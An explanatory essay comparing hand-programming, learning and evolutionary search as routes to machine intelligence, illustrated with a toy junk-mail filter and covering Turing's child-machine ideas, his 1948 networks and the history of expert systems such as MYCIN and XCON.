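# Programming, teaching or evolving machine intelligence: three routes and their record

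## What are the three ways to make a machine intelligent?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do tasks that require people to think, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. A new computer can do none of these until it is given the information it needs. That information can come from its builders' knowledge, from the system's own experience, or from a process that makes random changes to the system and keeps only some of the resulting versions. The British mathematician Alan Turing compared these three routes between 1948 and 1950, and engineers still use all of them.

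In hand-programming, people write a system's facts, rules and procedures directly into it. The chapter *What is deep learning* in *Deep Learning with Python* describes the ambitious form of this approach, in which programmers handcraft a set of explicit rules, large enough to make a machine intelligent, for manipulating knowledge they have stored in databases. A hand-programmed chess program, for example, gives up a bishop to save a rook because a programmer specified that rooks are worth more.

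A system learns by adjusting its parameters, which are numbers inside it, in response to data or rewards. People write the procedure for adjusting them but don't enter the resulting values by hand.

Evolutionary search works on many versions of a system at once. A program makes variants through random changes, scores each one, and uses the better ones to produce the next round. Miikkulainen (2026) adds in the lecture slides *The Basics* that the search usually begins with random solutions and may also recombine parts of two parents. Improvement happens from one round to the next, so no single variant has to improve while it exists.

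### One mail filter, built three times

A junk-mail filter small enough to work out on paper illustrates the difference. The filter checks whether a message contains the word "prize" and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. Each of these two features has a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the features that are present and blocks the message if the total exceeds 0.5. The two weights are its only parameters, and four messages serve as the test.

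| Message | Contains "prize" | Known sender | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | block |
| B | yes | yes | deliver |
| C | no | yes | deliver |
| D | no | no | deliver |

A person who knows about junk mail can set the weights **by hand**, giving "prize" a weight of 1 because it is suspicious and a friend's address a weight of −1 to cancel the suspicion. The totals for the four messages are then 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the filter blocks A and delivers the rest. The filter is right before it has handled any mail, but it doesn't change on its own. If the junk mailers switch from "prize" to "winner", it fails until somebody edits it.

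**By learning.** This time chance sets the starting weights, at 0.6 for "prize" and 0.2 for a known sender. Each message has a target, 1 for junk and 0 for wanted mail. After every mistake the filter applies one rule to each weight:

change in weight = 0.5 × (target − total) × feature

The feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and the 0.5 sets the size of the step. Message B arrives with a total of 0.8, so the filter wrongly blocks a friend's message. Both features are present, so each weight changes by 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.4, which leaves 0.2 and −0.2. Then message A arrives with a total of 0.2, and the filter wrongly lets the junk through. The weight for "prize" rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, while the other weight stays the same because its feature is absent. The weights are now 0.6 and −0.2, the totals are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0, and all four decisions are right.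 The filter learned that a known sender counts in a message's favour without being told so, but someone had to tell it which messages were junk.

The correction rule is based on how each weight affects the filter's score. Suppose that the score on a message is minus half the square of (target − total), so that a perfect answer scores 0 and a worse answer scores less. The gradient is a list of the rates at which the score changes as each parameter changes. For message B at the starting weights, the gradient is (−0.8, −0.8), so raising either weight by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.008. For message A, at the second mistake, it is (0.8, 0). The rule adds half the gradient to the weights, which moves them in the direction that raises the score. One mistake therefore yields a correction for every parameter that contributed to it.

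The filter is also the smallest possible neural network, with only one unit. A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose parameters determine its behaviour. Larger networks feed the output of some units into others, which makes it harder to work out how much a weight deep inside contributed to a mistake. A method called backpropagation solves this by computing the whole gradient in one backward pass.

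In **evolutionary search**, a program draws four pairs of weights at random and counts how many of the four messages each pair handles correctly. The four pairs are the population, and the test that scores them is the fitness function.

| Variant | Weight for "prize" | Weight for known sender | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

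The program keeps variant 1 and replaces the others with three randomly altered copies of it. If the copies have weights of (1.0, −0.2), (0.7, −0.3) and (0.6, 0.3), they score 3, 4 and 3. The second copy has solved the task after one generation.

A fitness of 3 did not show which weight was wrong, or whether to raise or lower it. The program generated a negative weight for known senders at random and kept it because of the test result. The count of correct decisions would have been useless to the learner, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. For example, variant 1 still scores 3 if its first weight drops from 0.9 to 0.89. Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), called this the "Mesa Phenomenon", after flat-topped hills, and warned that a search by small steps wanders aimlessly on flat ground. The learner avoided the problem because its designer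 had replaced the count with a smoother measure of error, while the evolutionary search took large random steps.

Minsky also described a method between the two. When nobody has a formula for the score, a program can change each parameter slightly, measure how the score changes, and estimate the gradient from the results. It uses trials, as evolutionary search does, and then follows the estimated gradient, as learning does.

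### A filter in daily use

SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, has the same design on a larger scale. People write its rules, each rule has a weight, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the rules it triggers. The developers at first found the weights with a genetic algorithm, which is evolutionary search on strings that encode solutions. On their page *Accuracy: Evolve A Better Filter*, they called the task "exactly the kind of problem a genetic algorithm is good at".

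In *Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool*, Stern (2004) then replaced the genetic algorithm with a one-unit neural network trained by gradient descent. The network corrects its weights as the toy filter does, except that it first passes the total through an S-shaped curve, which gives a value between 0 and 1, and scales each correction by the curve's slope. Training took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor of the time, compared with several hours on high-end machines for the genetic algorithm. This was fast enough for individual users to fit the weights to their own mail.

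When SpamAssassin's developers prepared version 3.3.0, they went back to the genetic algorithm after the faster learner "acted up", according to their instructions for the procedure. The instructions do not explain the fault, so the episode is poor evidence that evolution finds better weights. It does show how much human work either method needs. About seven volunteers sorted roughly a million messages by hand. The developers held constant the weights of rules they already trusted, let the search set the others, repaired by hand whatever the new weights broke, and put the result to a vote.

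Hand-programming requires labour from people who understand the task, but little computing and no examples. Learning shifts the labour to collecting and labelling data. Evolutionary search can work with only a test of success, but may have to run that test a great many times. The routes also differ in how well the makers can explain the result. Whoever typed 1 and −1 into the toy filter can give a reason for each number, whereas 0.6 and −0.2 came only from which mistakes happened in which order. A person can still reconstruct the reason for two weights, but nobody can do so for billions by reading them. Researchers who automate the design of learning methods face the same trade-offs. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of producing rules for reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards and penalties,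 on interpretability, the amount of experience required and training time as well as performance.

### Routes inside routes

The three routes overlap, because every artificial learner and every evolutionary search includes some hand-programming. In the toy example, a person chose the two features, the threshold and the learning rule, and wrote the fitness function.

In animals, learning builds on what evolution provides. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe natural selection as a form of optimisation that acts on the initial state of a brain. It equips the brain with reflexes and a greater capacity to learn, and the brain then learns from experience.

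The philosopher David Chalmers reproduced that arrangement on a computer in *The Evolution of Learning* (1990). Each member of the population was a learning rule, encoded as a string of 35 binary digits. The rule determined how much to change a connection's weight, given the input, the output, the correct answer and the present weight. To score a rule, the program made small networks with random weights, used the rule to train them on 20 sorting tasks, typically for ten passes through the examples, and measured how well they then performed. Guessing would give a fitness of 50%.

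The 40 random rules in each starting population scored between 40% and 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten separate runs averaged 92.3%. Two of the ten runs produced the delta rule, which engineers already knew well and which corrected the mail filter above. It changes each weight in proportion to its input times the difference between the correct answer and the output. Two other runs produced close variations on it. Each evolutionary run required up to 800,000 short training runs, since it tested 40 rules on 20 tasks in each of 1,000 generations.

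How well the evolved rules worked on new tasks depended on the variety of tasks they had evolved on. The rules that evolved on 20 tasks did almost as well on ten new ones, at 91.9%. When Chalmers evolved rules on a single task, they averaged 89.7% on that task and 53% on others, barely better than guessing. Those rules encoded the answer to one problem rather than a general ability to learn. Evolving rules on about ten tasks was enough for them to do about as well on new tasks as on the original ones.

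Chalmers concedes that he chose the four quantities and the form of the formula knowing that the delta rule would fit, so the search space was certain to contain a good answer. Finding it by selection among some 34 billion possible strings was still an achievement. But the result is little evidence of whether evolution can find a learning rule that nobody knows, and Chalmers expected that evolving backpropagation this way would require either a very complex code or one rigged to include it.

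Later work loosens that restriction by evolving whole programs. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved code that trains a neural network. Random edits mostly break such code, so a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) proposed the changes. The researchers prohibited several standard mechanisms to push the search away from rules that people had already invented. They ran each candidate 25 times, with five random starts on each of five control tasks, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. After ten generations and some tuning of numerical settings, the best rules were competitive with established ones. People set the tests and prohibitions, a trained model proposed the variants, and selection among them produced rules for learning.

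Experience can also shape a learning rule. *DiscoRL*, a system that Oh and colleagues published in 2025, derived its rule from the experience of learning agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that this rule can match or surpass human-designed ones on three sets of video-game tests. It is not always clear what counts as learning. The review *Learning and evolution* describes 1995 work in which Yamauchi and Beer evolved networks that appear to learn from rewards although their weights never change, because the changing activity of their units serves as memory.

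A label such as "learning system" refers to the method that produced most of a system's design. A chess program is still hand-programmed if programmers wrote in its knowledge and used learning only to adjust a few numbers. A language model counts as a learning system, even though engineers wrote all the code that trains it, because it learned language from text. Chalmers's experiment counts as evolutionary search, even though everything it produced was a learner.

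## What did Turing propose, and why a child machine?

Turing worked out his ideas on machine intelligence in three texts over about three years. He wrote the report *Intelligent Machinery* in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London, where he was designing a computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether a computer could do well in the "imitation game", in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He compared the three routes in section 7, the last section of that paper. In a talk around 1951, he added a plan for the machine's schooling.

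He opened that section by admitting that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and he offered analogies instead. He suggested that most minds respond to an idea with less than one idea of their own, much as a neutron entering a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that dies away. In a few minds one idea leads to a whole theory, as one neutron can start a growing reaction in a pile above the critical size, and he wondered whether a machine could do the same. He called such passages "recitations tending to produce belief" and moved on to the practical question of how anyone would produce the program. His case for the child machine is therefore mostly about the labour of producing that program.

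### The price of writing an adult mind

Turing expected programming to be harder than engineering. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower values, believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a small fraction of that storage, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9. That is 125 megabytes, or half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It is also about 6,000 times the capacity of the computer at Manchester University, where he then worked, which held about 165,000 binary digits. He thought 10^7 was practicable with existing techniques. He was not worried about speed, because the computer parts that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

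The labour estimate started from his own output, about 1,000 digits of program a day:

10^9 digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 10^6 working days

10^6 working days ÷ 60 workers ≈ 16,700 days each

16,700 days ÷ 50 years ≈ 333 days a year

Sixty people could thus do the job in fifty years if they took only about a month off each year and "nothing went into the waste-paper basket", but Turing wanted a faster method.

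Only the 1,000 digits a day in this sum came from experience. The 10^9 was a guess about a program that nobody had written. The total of 3,000 worker-years is not prohibitive either, since a company with 3,000 programmers could do that much work in a year. The sum leaves out the harder part of the job, which is working out what the 10^9 digits should be. The people who later wrote common-sense knowledge into the system Cyc by hand had to do that part too. Turing's estimate shows that hand-programming would be slow even if the programmers always knew what to write next.

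### A notebook with blank pages

Turing then attributed the adult mind to three things: its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer imitating an adult mind would have to reproduce the result of all three, while one imitating a child's mind could write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped that the mechanism was small enough to be easy to program, and assumed as a first approximation that the machine would need about as much teaching as a human child.

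Turing had little evidence for his hope that a child's brain contains so little mechanism that something like it could be easily programmed. In 1948 he had described an infant's cortex as an "unorganised machine", a largely random network that suitable training can organise, and had found this picture satisfactory on genetic grounds. Webster's *Unorganized machines and the brain* gives the genetic argument that DNA can't hold enough information to specify the position and connections of every neuron. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the initial mechanism is small enough to program easily. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can carry two binary digits, so it can hold at most about 6 × 10^9 binary digits, six times what Turing allowed for the whole adult program. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, but that part could still hold far more mechanism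 than a programmer could easily write. Turing's assumption that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child has held up less well, at least for large language models, which take in far more text than any child hears.

Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, Turing wrote. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He set out the likeness to evolution in three lines:

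| In the experiment | In evolution |
|---|---|
| Structure of the child machine | Hereditary material |
| Changes to the child machine | Mutations |
| Judgment of the experimenter | Natural selection |

Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than natural evolution. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, whereas a person can judge a machine by watching what it does. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for a lucky accident, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. The score in an ordinary evolutionary search doesn't show what to change, though a language model can now propose changes, as one did for Sygkounas and colleagues.

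How much the experimenter gains depends on how long each trial takes. In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that a person absorbs other people's techniques for the first twenty years of life. If each machine also needed twenty years with one full-time teacher, the 3,000 worker-years he hoped to save would be enough to teach only 150 machines. Chalmers's search for a learning rule was feasible only because each training run was short and needed no human teacher.

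Turing had already suggested a way round this in 1948. Once electronic computers were available, he wrote, one could program the "teaching policies" too, let pupil and teacher run together for a long time, and then "break in as a kind of 'inspector of schools'". Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, read this passage as a sketch of the research that neural-network engineers later carried out. Programming the teacher also removes most of the human labour from each trial. Turing didn't repeat the idea in his 1950 paper, and the paper's argument is weaker without it.

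### How much can a reward teach?

Turing's simplest child machines learn from two signals, punishment and reward. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward makes it more likely to. Engineers now call this reinforcement learning. Turing added that defining punishment and reward this way doesn't assume the machine has feelings.

Turing also saw a limit to teaching by reward and punishment. He argued that if the teacher has no other way of communicating, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Each one answers a single yes-or-no question, so 20 of them can single out one possibility among 2^20, or about a million. His example was a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. Even if the child always halves the remaining possibilities,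 finding one letter out of 26 takes about 4.7 answers, so a line of 30 letters takes about 140. A teacher could read the line aloud in a few seconds. At the scale of the imitation game, passing on 10^9 binary digits through rewards and punishments alone, at one a second, would take almost 32 years without a break.

Turing prefaced the limit with "roughly speaking", and it needs some qualification. The timing of a signal can carry information, and so can its absence. The limit also applies only to what comes from the teacher, so a pupil that observes its surroundings can learn a great deal that nobody rewards.

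Turing therefore proposed adding other channels of communication, which he called "unemotional". The teacher first uses rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders sent through these channels in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and then teaches mainly by giving orders. A single order can carry as much information as hundreds of rewards, so the teacher needs far fewer rewards and punishments.

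Turing considered how much the machine should contain before its lessons begin. He wrote that it could be made as simple as possible or programmed with a complete system of logical inference. With the second option, most of the store would hold definitions and propositions, each marked with a status such as established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority. Some propositions would be commands, which the machine would carry out automatically once they counted as well established. Suppose the teacher says "Do your homework now". The machine records as a fact that the teacher said this. It already holds the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, so it derives the command as well established and starts the homework.

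A logical system permits many possible next steps, so the machine would also need commands about which rule to apply when. Turing said these choices distinguish a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both are sound. The teacher could supply some of these commands, and the machine could work out others from experience, such as a command to use the method that has proved quicker.

Building in a logical system loses much of the advantage of starting with a nearly blank machine, because people would have to write the whole system by hand. In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Muggleton (2012) reads the 1950 paper as a fifty-year research programme for reaching AI through machine learning based on logic. The homework passage supports this reading, but Turing introduced it by remarking that opinions may vary. At the end of the paper,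 he suggested two ways to begin: teaching the machine an abstract activity such as chess, or buying it the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that people should try both.

### Teachers who don't know what is going on inside

Turing argued that a machine can change its own rules without contradiction, even though its rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, because the rules that change are more modest and temporary than the ones that stay fixed. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. The junk-mail filter described earlier works this way, changing its weights with every mistake but never its correction rule.

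Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, but can still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. Turing used this contrast to answer an objection from Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that a planned mechanical computer could do only what people know how to order it to do. The objection is much weaker if the teacher can't follow how the machine has come to work.

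Turing had already argued in 1948 that a teacher doesn't get the credit for a pupil's discoveries and wouldn't expect to foresee them in detail. According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, somebody's rough notes of a discussion at Manchester in October 1949, he said that one may "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason. Early in the 1950 paper, he said he wanted to include machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work because they used a largely experimental method.

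The experimenter's advantage over evolution depended on tracing a weakness to its cause, which is hard when the teacher knows little about what is happening inside the machine. Turing partly avoids this conflict, because he expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest in the later education of a machine whose initial design had already proved itself. Someone who wrote the child program can understand it without understanding what years of lessons have added. But some weaknesses show up only after the lessons. The experimenter then has to decide whether the design or the education caused them, and may do little better than guess without seeing inside the machine.

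Turing also recommended some randomness in the machine. He treated learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and illustrated two ways of searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and go up, or draw numbers at random. The systematic search may have to cross a long stretch without solutions. The random search may try the same number twice, but this matters little if there are many solutions, and Turing thought there were probably many satisfactory forms of behaviour. His puzzle, however, has only one solution, 81, which the systematic search reaches on its 31st try, while random draws need about 150 on average. His recommendation therefore depends on the guess that good behaviours are plentiful, for which he gave no evidence.

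### The networks of 1948

Turing had tried to build something in the 1948 report. It was first published in 1968, and a 1969 reprint misdated it to 1947. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, dates it to the summer of 1948 because the text refers to the Manchester computer as it was working that July.

Turing described two kinds of random network. In an A-type network, every unit has two inputs and is 0 or 1 at each tick of a clock. Its next state is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. With the right wiring, such units can compute any function of on-off signals, but the wiring here is random. To allow training, Turing put a switch made of three units into every connection and called the result a B-type network. A trainer can set each switch to reverse the signal or to replace it with a constant 1, which in effect cuts the connection. Turing claimed that with enough units and the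 right settings a B-type network would do any required job, but he left out a formal proof.

Copeland and Proudfoot point out that the claim is false as it stands. If both of a unit's switches reverse their signals, the unit gives 1 whenever at least one of the original signals is 1. If one switch cuts its connection, the unit copies the other signal, and if both do, it gives 0. In all these cases, changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, and the same is true of networks built from these units. But "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, changes from 1 to 0 when the second input also becomes 1, so no B-type network can compute it.

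Copeland and Proudfoot offer an easy repair, which is to put two switches in a row so that the second reversal restores the signal. In *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*, Webster calls this redundant and prefers to leave some connections without a switch. He also complains that the pair later presented the doubled switch in a magazine article as Turing's own design. The dispute matters for the historical record, but either repair makes a trainable network possible.

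A more serious gap is that Turing had no method for finding the right settings. If each connection can be either reversed or cut, a network with only 100 connections has 2^100, or about 10^30, possible settings. Copeland and Proudfoot argue that the key to later success was the use of connections with adjustable weights, because a training method can move a weight towards the right value a little at a time. Turing's switches allow only what they call "a savage all-or-nothing shift".

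Copeland and Proudfoot say Turing was probably the first person to consider computing with random networks of simple neuron-like units. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published a mathematical account of networks of on-off neurons in 1943, but they said very little about learning. On Copeland and Proudfoot's reading, which the evidence supports, the idea of training an initially random network to do a specified task was Turing's own. He had the network and planned to simulate it on a computer and automate the teaching, but he lacked the learning rule that would have made the plan work. His report also seems to have been unknown to the people who developed neural networks in the 1950s, so it probably didn't influence their work.

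### A machine that learned from pleasure and pain

The machine that Turing actually trained, which he called P-type, was not a network. It has a numbered set of states, each with an outward action, and a table that decides which state comes next. At the start most of the table is blank. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified version with five states:

| State | Action | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | blank |
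| 2 | B | 0, permanent |
| 3 | B | 1, tentative |
| 4 | A | blank |
| 5 | B | 1, permanent |

To find its next state, the machine doubles the number of its present state, adds the choice (0 or 1), divides by 5 and takes the remainder. From state 2 it does B and goes to state 4. There it does A, but the table has a blank for the choice, so the machine picks one at random, say 0, and enters it as tentative. Twice 4 plus 0 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3, so it goes to state 3. There it does B, and twice 3 plus 1 is 7, which returns it to state 2. Unless the trainer intervenes, it now repeats B, A, B forever. Pleasure makes every tentative choice in the table permanent, while pain erases them all, including any that were right.

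This design illustrates the information limit. Suppose a task depends on ten particular choices. If the trainer sees only whether the whole performance succeeds, the machine needs about 1,000 attempts to get all ten right by chance. A trainer who can judge each choice as the machine makes it needs about 20 signals, but has to know the right table in advance.

Turing trained his machine in the second way. He worked on paper, carrying out each step himself, and gave the machine a tape as external memory. He first ran it for thousands of steps under continuous pain and worked out its hidden table from its visible actions. Then he planned the table he wanted, and finally he let the machine run freely while he rewarded right choices and punished wrong ones. The result was a universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine if given the right instructions. He called the technique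 "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was not much like how people teach a child.

That judgment was fair. The trainer knew the inside of the machine completely and had designed the finished table before the lessons started, so the exercise was closer to slow hand-programming than to education. It proved that rewards and punishments can in principle turn a mostly blank machine into one that can run any program. It did not show whether they can do so when the teacher hasn't already worked out the table. Copeland and Proudfoot conclude that, as a search for ways to teach, the experiments "were not a success".

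In the 1950 paper, Turing reported that he had taught "one such child-machine" a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Copeland and Proudfoot take this to be the P-type machine. Copeland links the same machine to a 1952 BBC discussion, in which Turing said he had needed to intervene a great deal to teach a machine some simple operation, because it "learnt so slowly". The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson asked him who had been learning, he or the machine. "I suppose we both were," Turing replied. Turing didn't name the machine on either occasion, and "some simple operation" is an odd description of a universal machine, so he may have had a later experiment in mind.

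Decades later Rouly, in *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, implemented the design on computers. In one experiment, simulated mice had to find food by smell before they starved. A control group of 255 mice that could smell but had no P-type learner failed. Of 255 mice with the learner, most also failed, several did marginally well, and three kept going until Rouly had to stop them. The average mouse made 2,870 movements, and these three made about 20,000. The three had learned to stay near the food instead of exploring. Rouly had added a library of ready-made behaviours suited to a mouse, so even the mice with the learner started far from blank. The experiment confirms that the mechanism can learn without a teacher who knows the answer, though it seldom does.

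### Three kinds of search, and a schoolmaster

Near the end of the 1948 report, Turing treated both learning and evolution as search, and proposed that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". In an intellectual search, one person or machine looks for something with a required property, such as a proof or a number. What he called a genetical or evolutionary search is a search for a combination of genes, and the test is survival. He took the remarkable success of evolutionary search as some support for his view of thinking. In a cultural search, which the human community carries out as a whole, people absorb the techniques of others, and a few make discoveries and pass them on. He thought that an isolated person develops no intellectual power.

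Turing's passage on genetical search is about natural evolution and doesn't mention B-type networks. Webster reads it as an early proposal to train those networks with a genetic algorithm, but Turing did not propose this. The method does work on small tasks, and Webster has used it to evolve several networks, including one that adds two binary digits. He scored each candidate by how many of the four possible sums it got right. When Turing returned to evolution in 1950, he used it as a model for improving the design of the child machine, with a human experimenter in charge.

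The cultural search explains why Turing gave so much weight to teaching. If most of what a clever adult knows comes from other people, a machine without teachers would have to rediscover it all. In the talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, which Copeland dates to about 1951, Turing said that one could start with a comparatively simple machine and transform it through a suitable range of experience. Choosing those experiences well, which he called education, would speed up the process. He argued by analogy with humans that education was essential in practice for getting a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time.

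The talk also includes a safeguard that the 1950 paper lacks. A teacher could easily arrange the machine's experiences so that they automatically built it into a form chosen beforehand, which Turing called a gross form of cheating, almost on a par with hiding a man inside. He therefore proposed dividing the work between a schoolmaster and a mechanic. The schoolmaster would be highly competent and would teach the machine through a typewriter, without detailed knowledge of how it worked. The mechanic, who had built the machine, could maintain it but not take part in the teaching. If it went wrong, he could restore it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons. Turing meant this division as a check on the mechanic's honesty and did not want it in the experimental stages. His own P-type training would have failed the check, because he had been both schoolmaster and mechanic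 and had planned the outcome.

Turing's forecasts leave some doubt about how soon he expected such a pupil. In 1950 he believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage of 10^9 would play the imitation game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. In the 1952 discussion, his colleague Max Newman asked about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing said that was at least 100 years away. He may have given a longer estimate because the test was harder. He also said then that real success would require machines that learn more quickly. He hoped for a "snowball effect", in which each thing a machine learned made the next one easier, though he gave no example from his own machine. If a machine showed no such effect under teaching, he said, it lacked something.

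## How far did writing knowledge in by hand get?

Researchers who took up hand-programming after Turing usually divided a system into two parts. The knowledge base holds facts and if-then rules in a formal language. The inference engine is a program that applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. The engine contains no facts or rules about the subject itself, so the same engine can work with rules about medicine, geology or tax.

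Three rules for a school nurse are enough to show the process:

1. If X has reddish spots and the spots are spreading, X has a rash.
2. If X has a rash and has never had a measles vaccine, X has measles.
3. If X has measles, X must stay at home for four days.

The nurse enters three facts about a girl called Anna: she has reddish spots, they are spreading, and she has never had the vaccine. The engine looks for a rule whose conditions are all among the facts. At first only rule 1 qualifies, so the engine adds "Anna has a rash". Rule 2's conditions are now met, so the engine adds "Anna has measles", and rule 3 then adds that she must stay at home for four days. The engine needed a chain of three rules to get from spots to staying at home, and it can print that chain as an explanation. It can also work backwards, starting from the question of whether Anna must stay at home and asking the nurse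 only for facts that affect the answer.

Suppose somebody enters the details of a rusty car. It has spreading reddish spots and has never had a measles vaccine, so the rules conclude that it has measles and must stay at home for four days. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat often told a story about a medical program that diagnosed his car with measles in this way. Adding "X is a person" to rule 1 would exclude the car, but not a child whose red face paint is running. Somebody has to notice each such case and add another condition. Engineers call a system brittle if it works on the cases its writers had in mind and fails absurdly on others.

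### From general reasoning to expert rules

The first well-known reasoning programs contained little knowledge. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It looked for proofs by working backwards from the theorem, and proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic.

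Their next program, the General Problem Solver of 1957, compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an action that reduces differences of that kind. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon's illustration was a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the goal. The program solved puzzles this way, but people had to write the table of differences and actions for each puzzle. It also failed on larger problems, because there were too many sequences of actions to search. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps.

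Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University drew the opposite lesson from his work on DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He concluded that a program's power comes mainly from the knowledge it contains about its subject, and much less from its method of reasoning. This was the founding idea of expert systems, which apply hand-written if-then rules taken from specialists.

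MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. The version that Russell and Norvig's textbook compares with human doctors had about 450 rules. One rule identified an organism as a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7, if it was Gram-positive, spherical and grew in chains. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN combined them as 0.7 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.82. It reasoned backwards from possible diagnoses, and a doctor could type WHY to see the rule behind a question it asked.

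In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a test of MYCIN. They collected treatment recommendations for ten patients with meningitis from the program and from people at Stanford, and added the treatments the patients had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged each recommendation without being told where it came from. A perfect score was 80 approvals.

| Source of the recommendations | Approvals out of 80 |
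|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 |
| Highest-scoring faculty specialist | 50 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 |
| Resident doctor | 36 |
| Lowest-scoring faculty specialist | 34 |
| Medical student | 24 |

A lead of two approvals across ten patients is not meaningful, but the test is good evidence that a few hundred rules could match specialists on a narrow task. It also shows how much the specialists disagreed, since they rejected more than a third of even the best set of recommendations. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Each consultation required typing answers to a long series of questions, and the program covered only a few kinds of infection.

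John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote XCON in 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered their VAX computers part by part, down to the cables. The program checked each order and worked out which components belonged together. It went into daily use at a factory in New Hampshire in 1980, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent. Two estimates put the company's savings at $25 million and $40 million a year.

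XCON needed constant upkeep to deliver these savings. Accounts of its size differ, partly because it kept growing. One common figure is 2,500 rules, while Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen counted 6,200 in 1987 and reported that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The company kept bringing out new components, and each one could make old rules wrong.

### The bottleneck

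Feigenbaum called getting knowledge out of specialists and into programs the critical bottleneck of AI. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran them on real cases, and went back to the specialist with the program's mistakes. Faster computers did not shorten this work. Specialists often can't say how they reach a judgment, and they discover a missing condition only when they see the program go wrong. They may also contradict one another, as McDermott's experts at Digital sometimes did about how to configure a computer. Settling their disputes improved the machines the company delivered.

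The commercial boom ended in the late 1980s. Many firms had built their expert systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, once cheaper ordinary workstations could run the same programs. Upkeep probably explains better than the change in hardware why so many buyers lost interest in the programs too. Digital could afford to revise thousands of rules a year because XCON handled nearly all its orders, but few companies had a task that valuable. By 1995, Lenat had spent eleven years on the largest attempt anyone has made at symbolic AI, the kind that works with explicit facts and rules. In *CYC*, he described the rest of the world as disillusioned with it (Lenat, 1995).

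### How two programs that ran out of ideas led to Cyc

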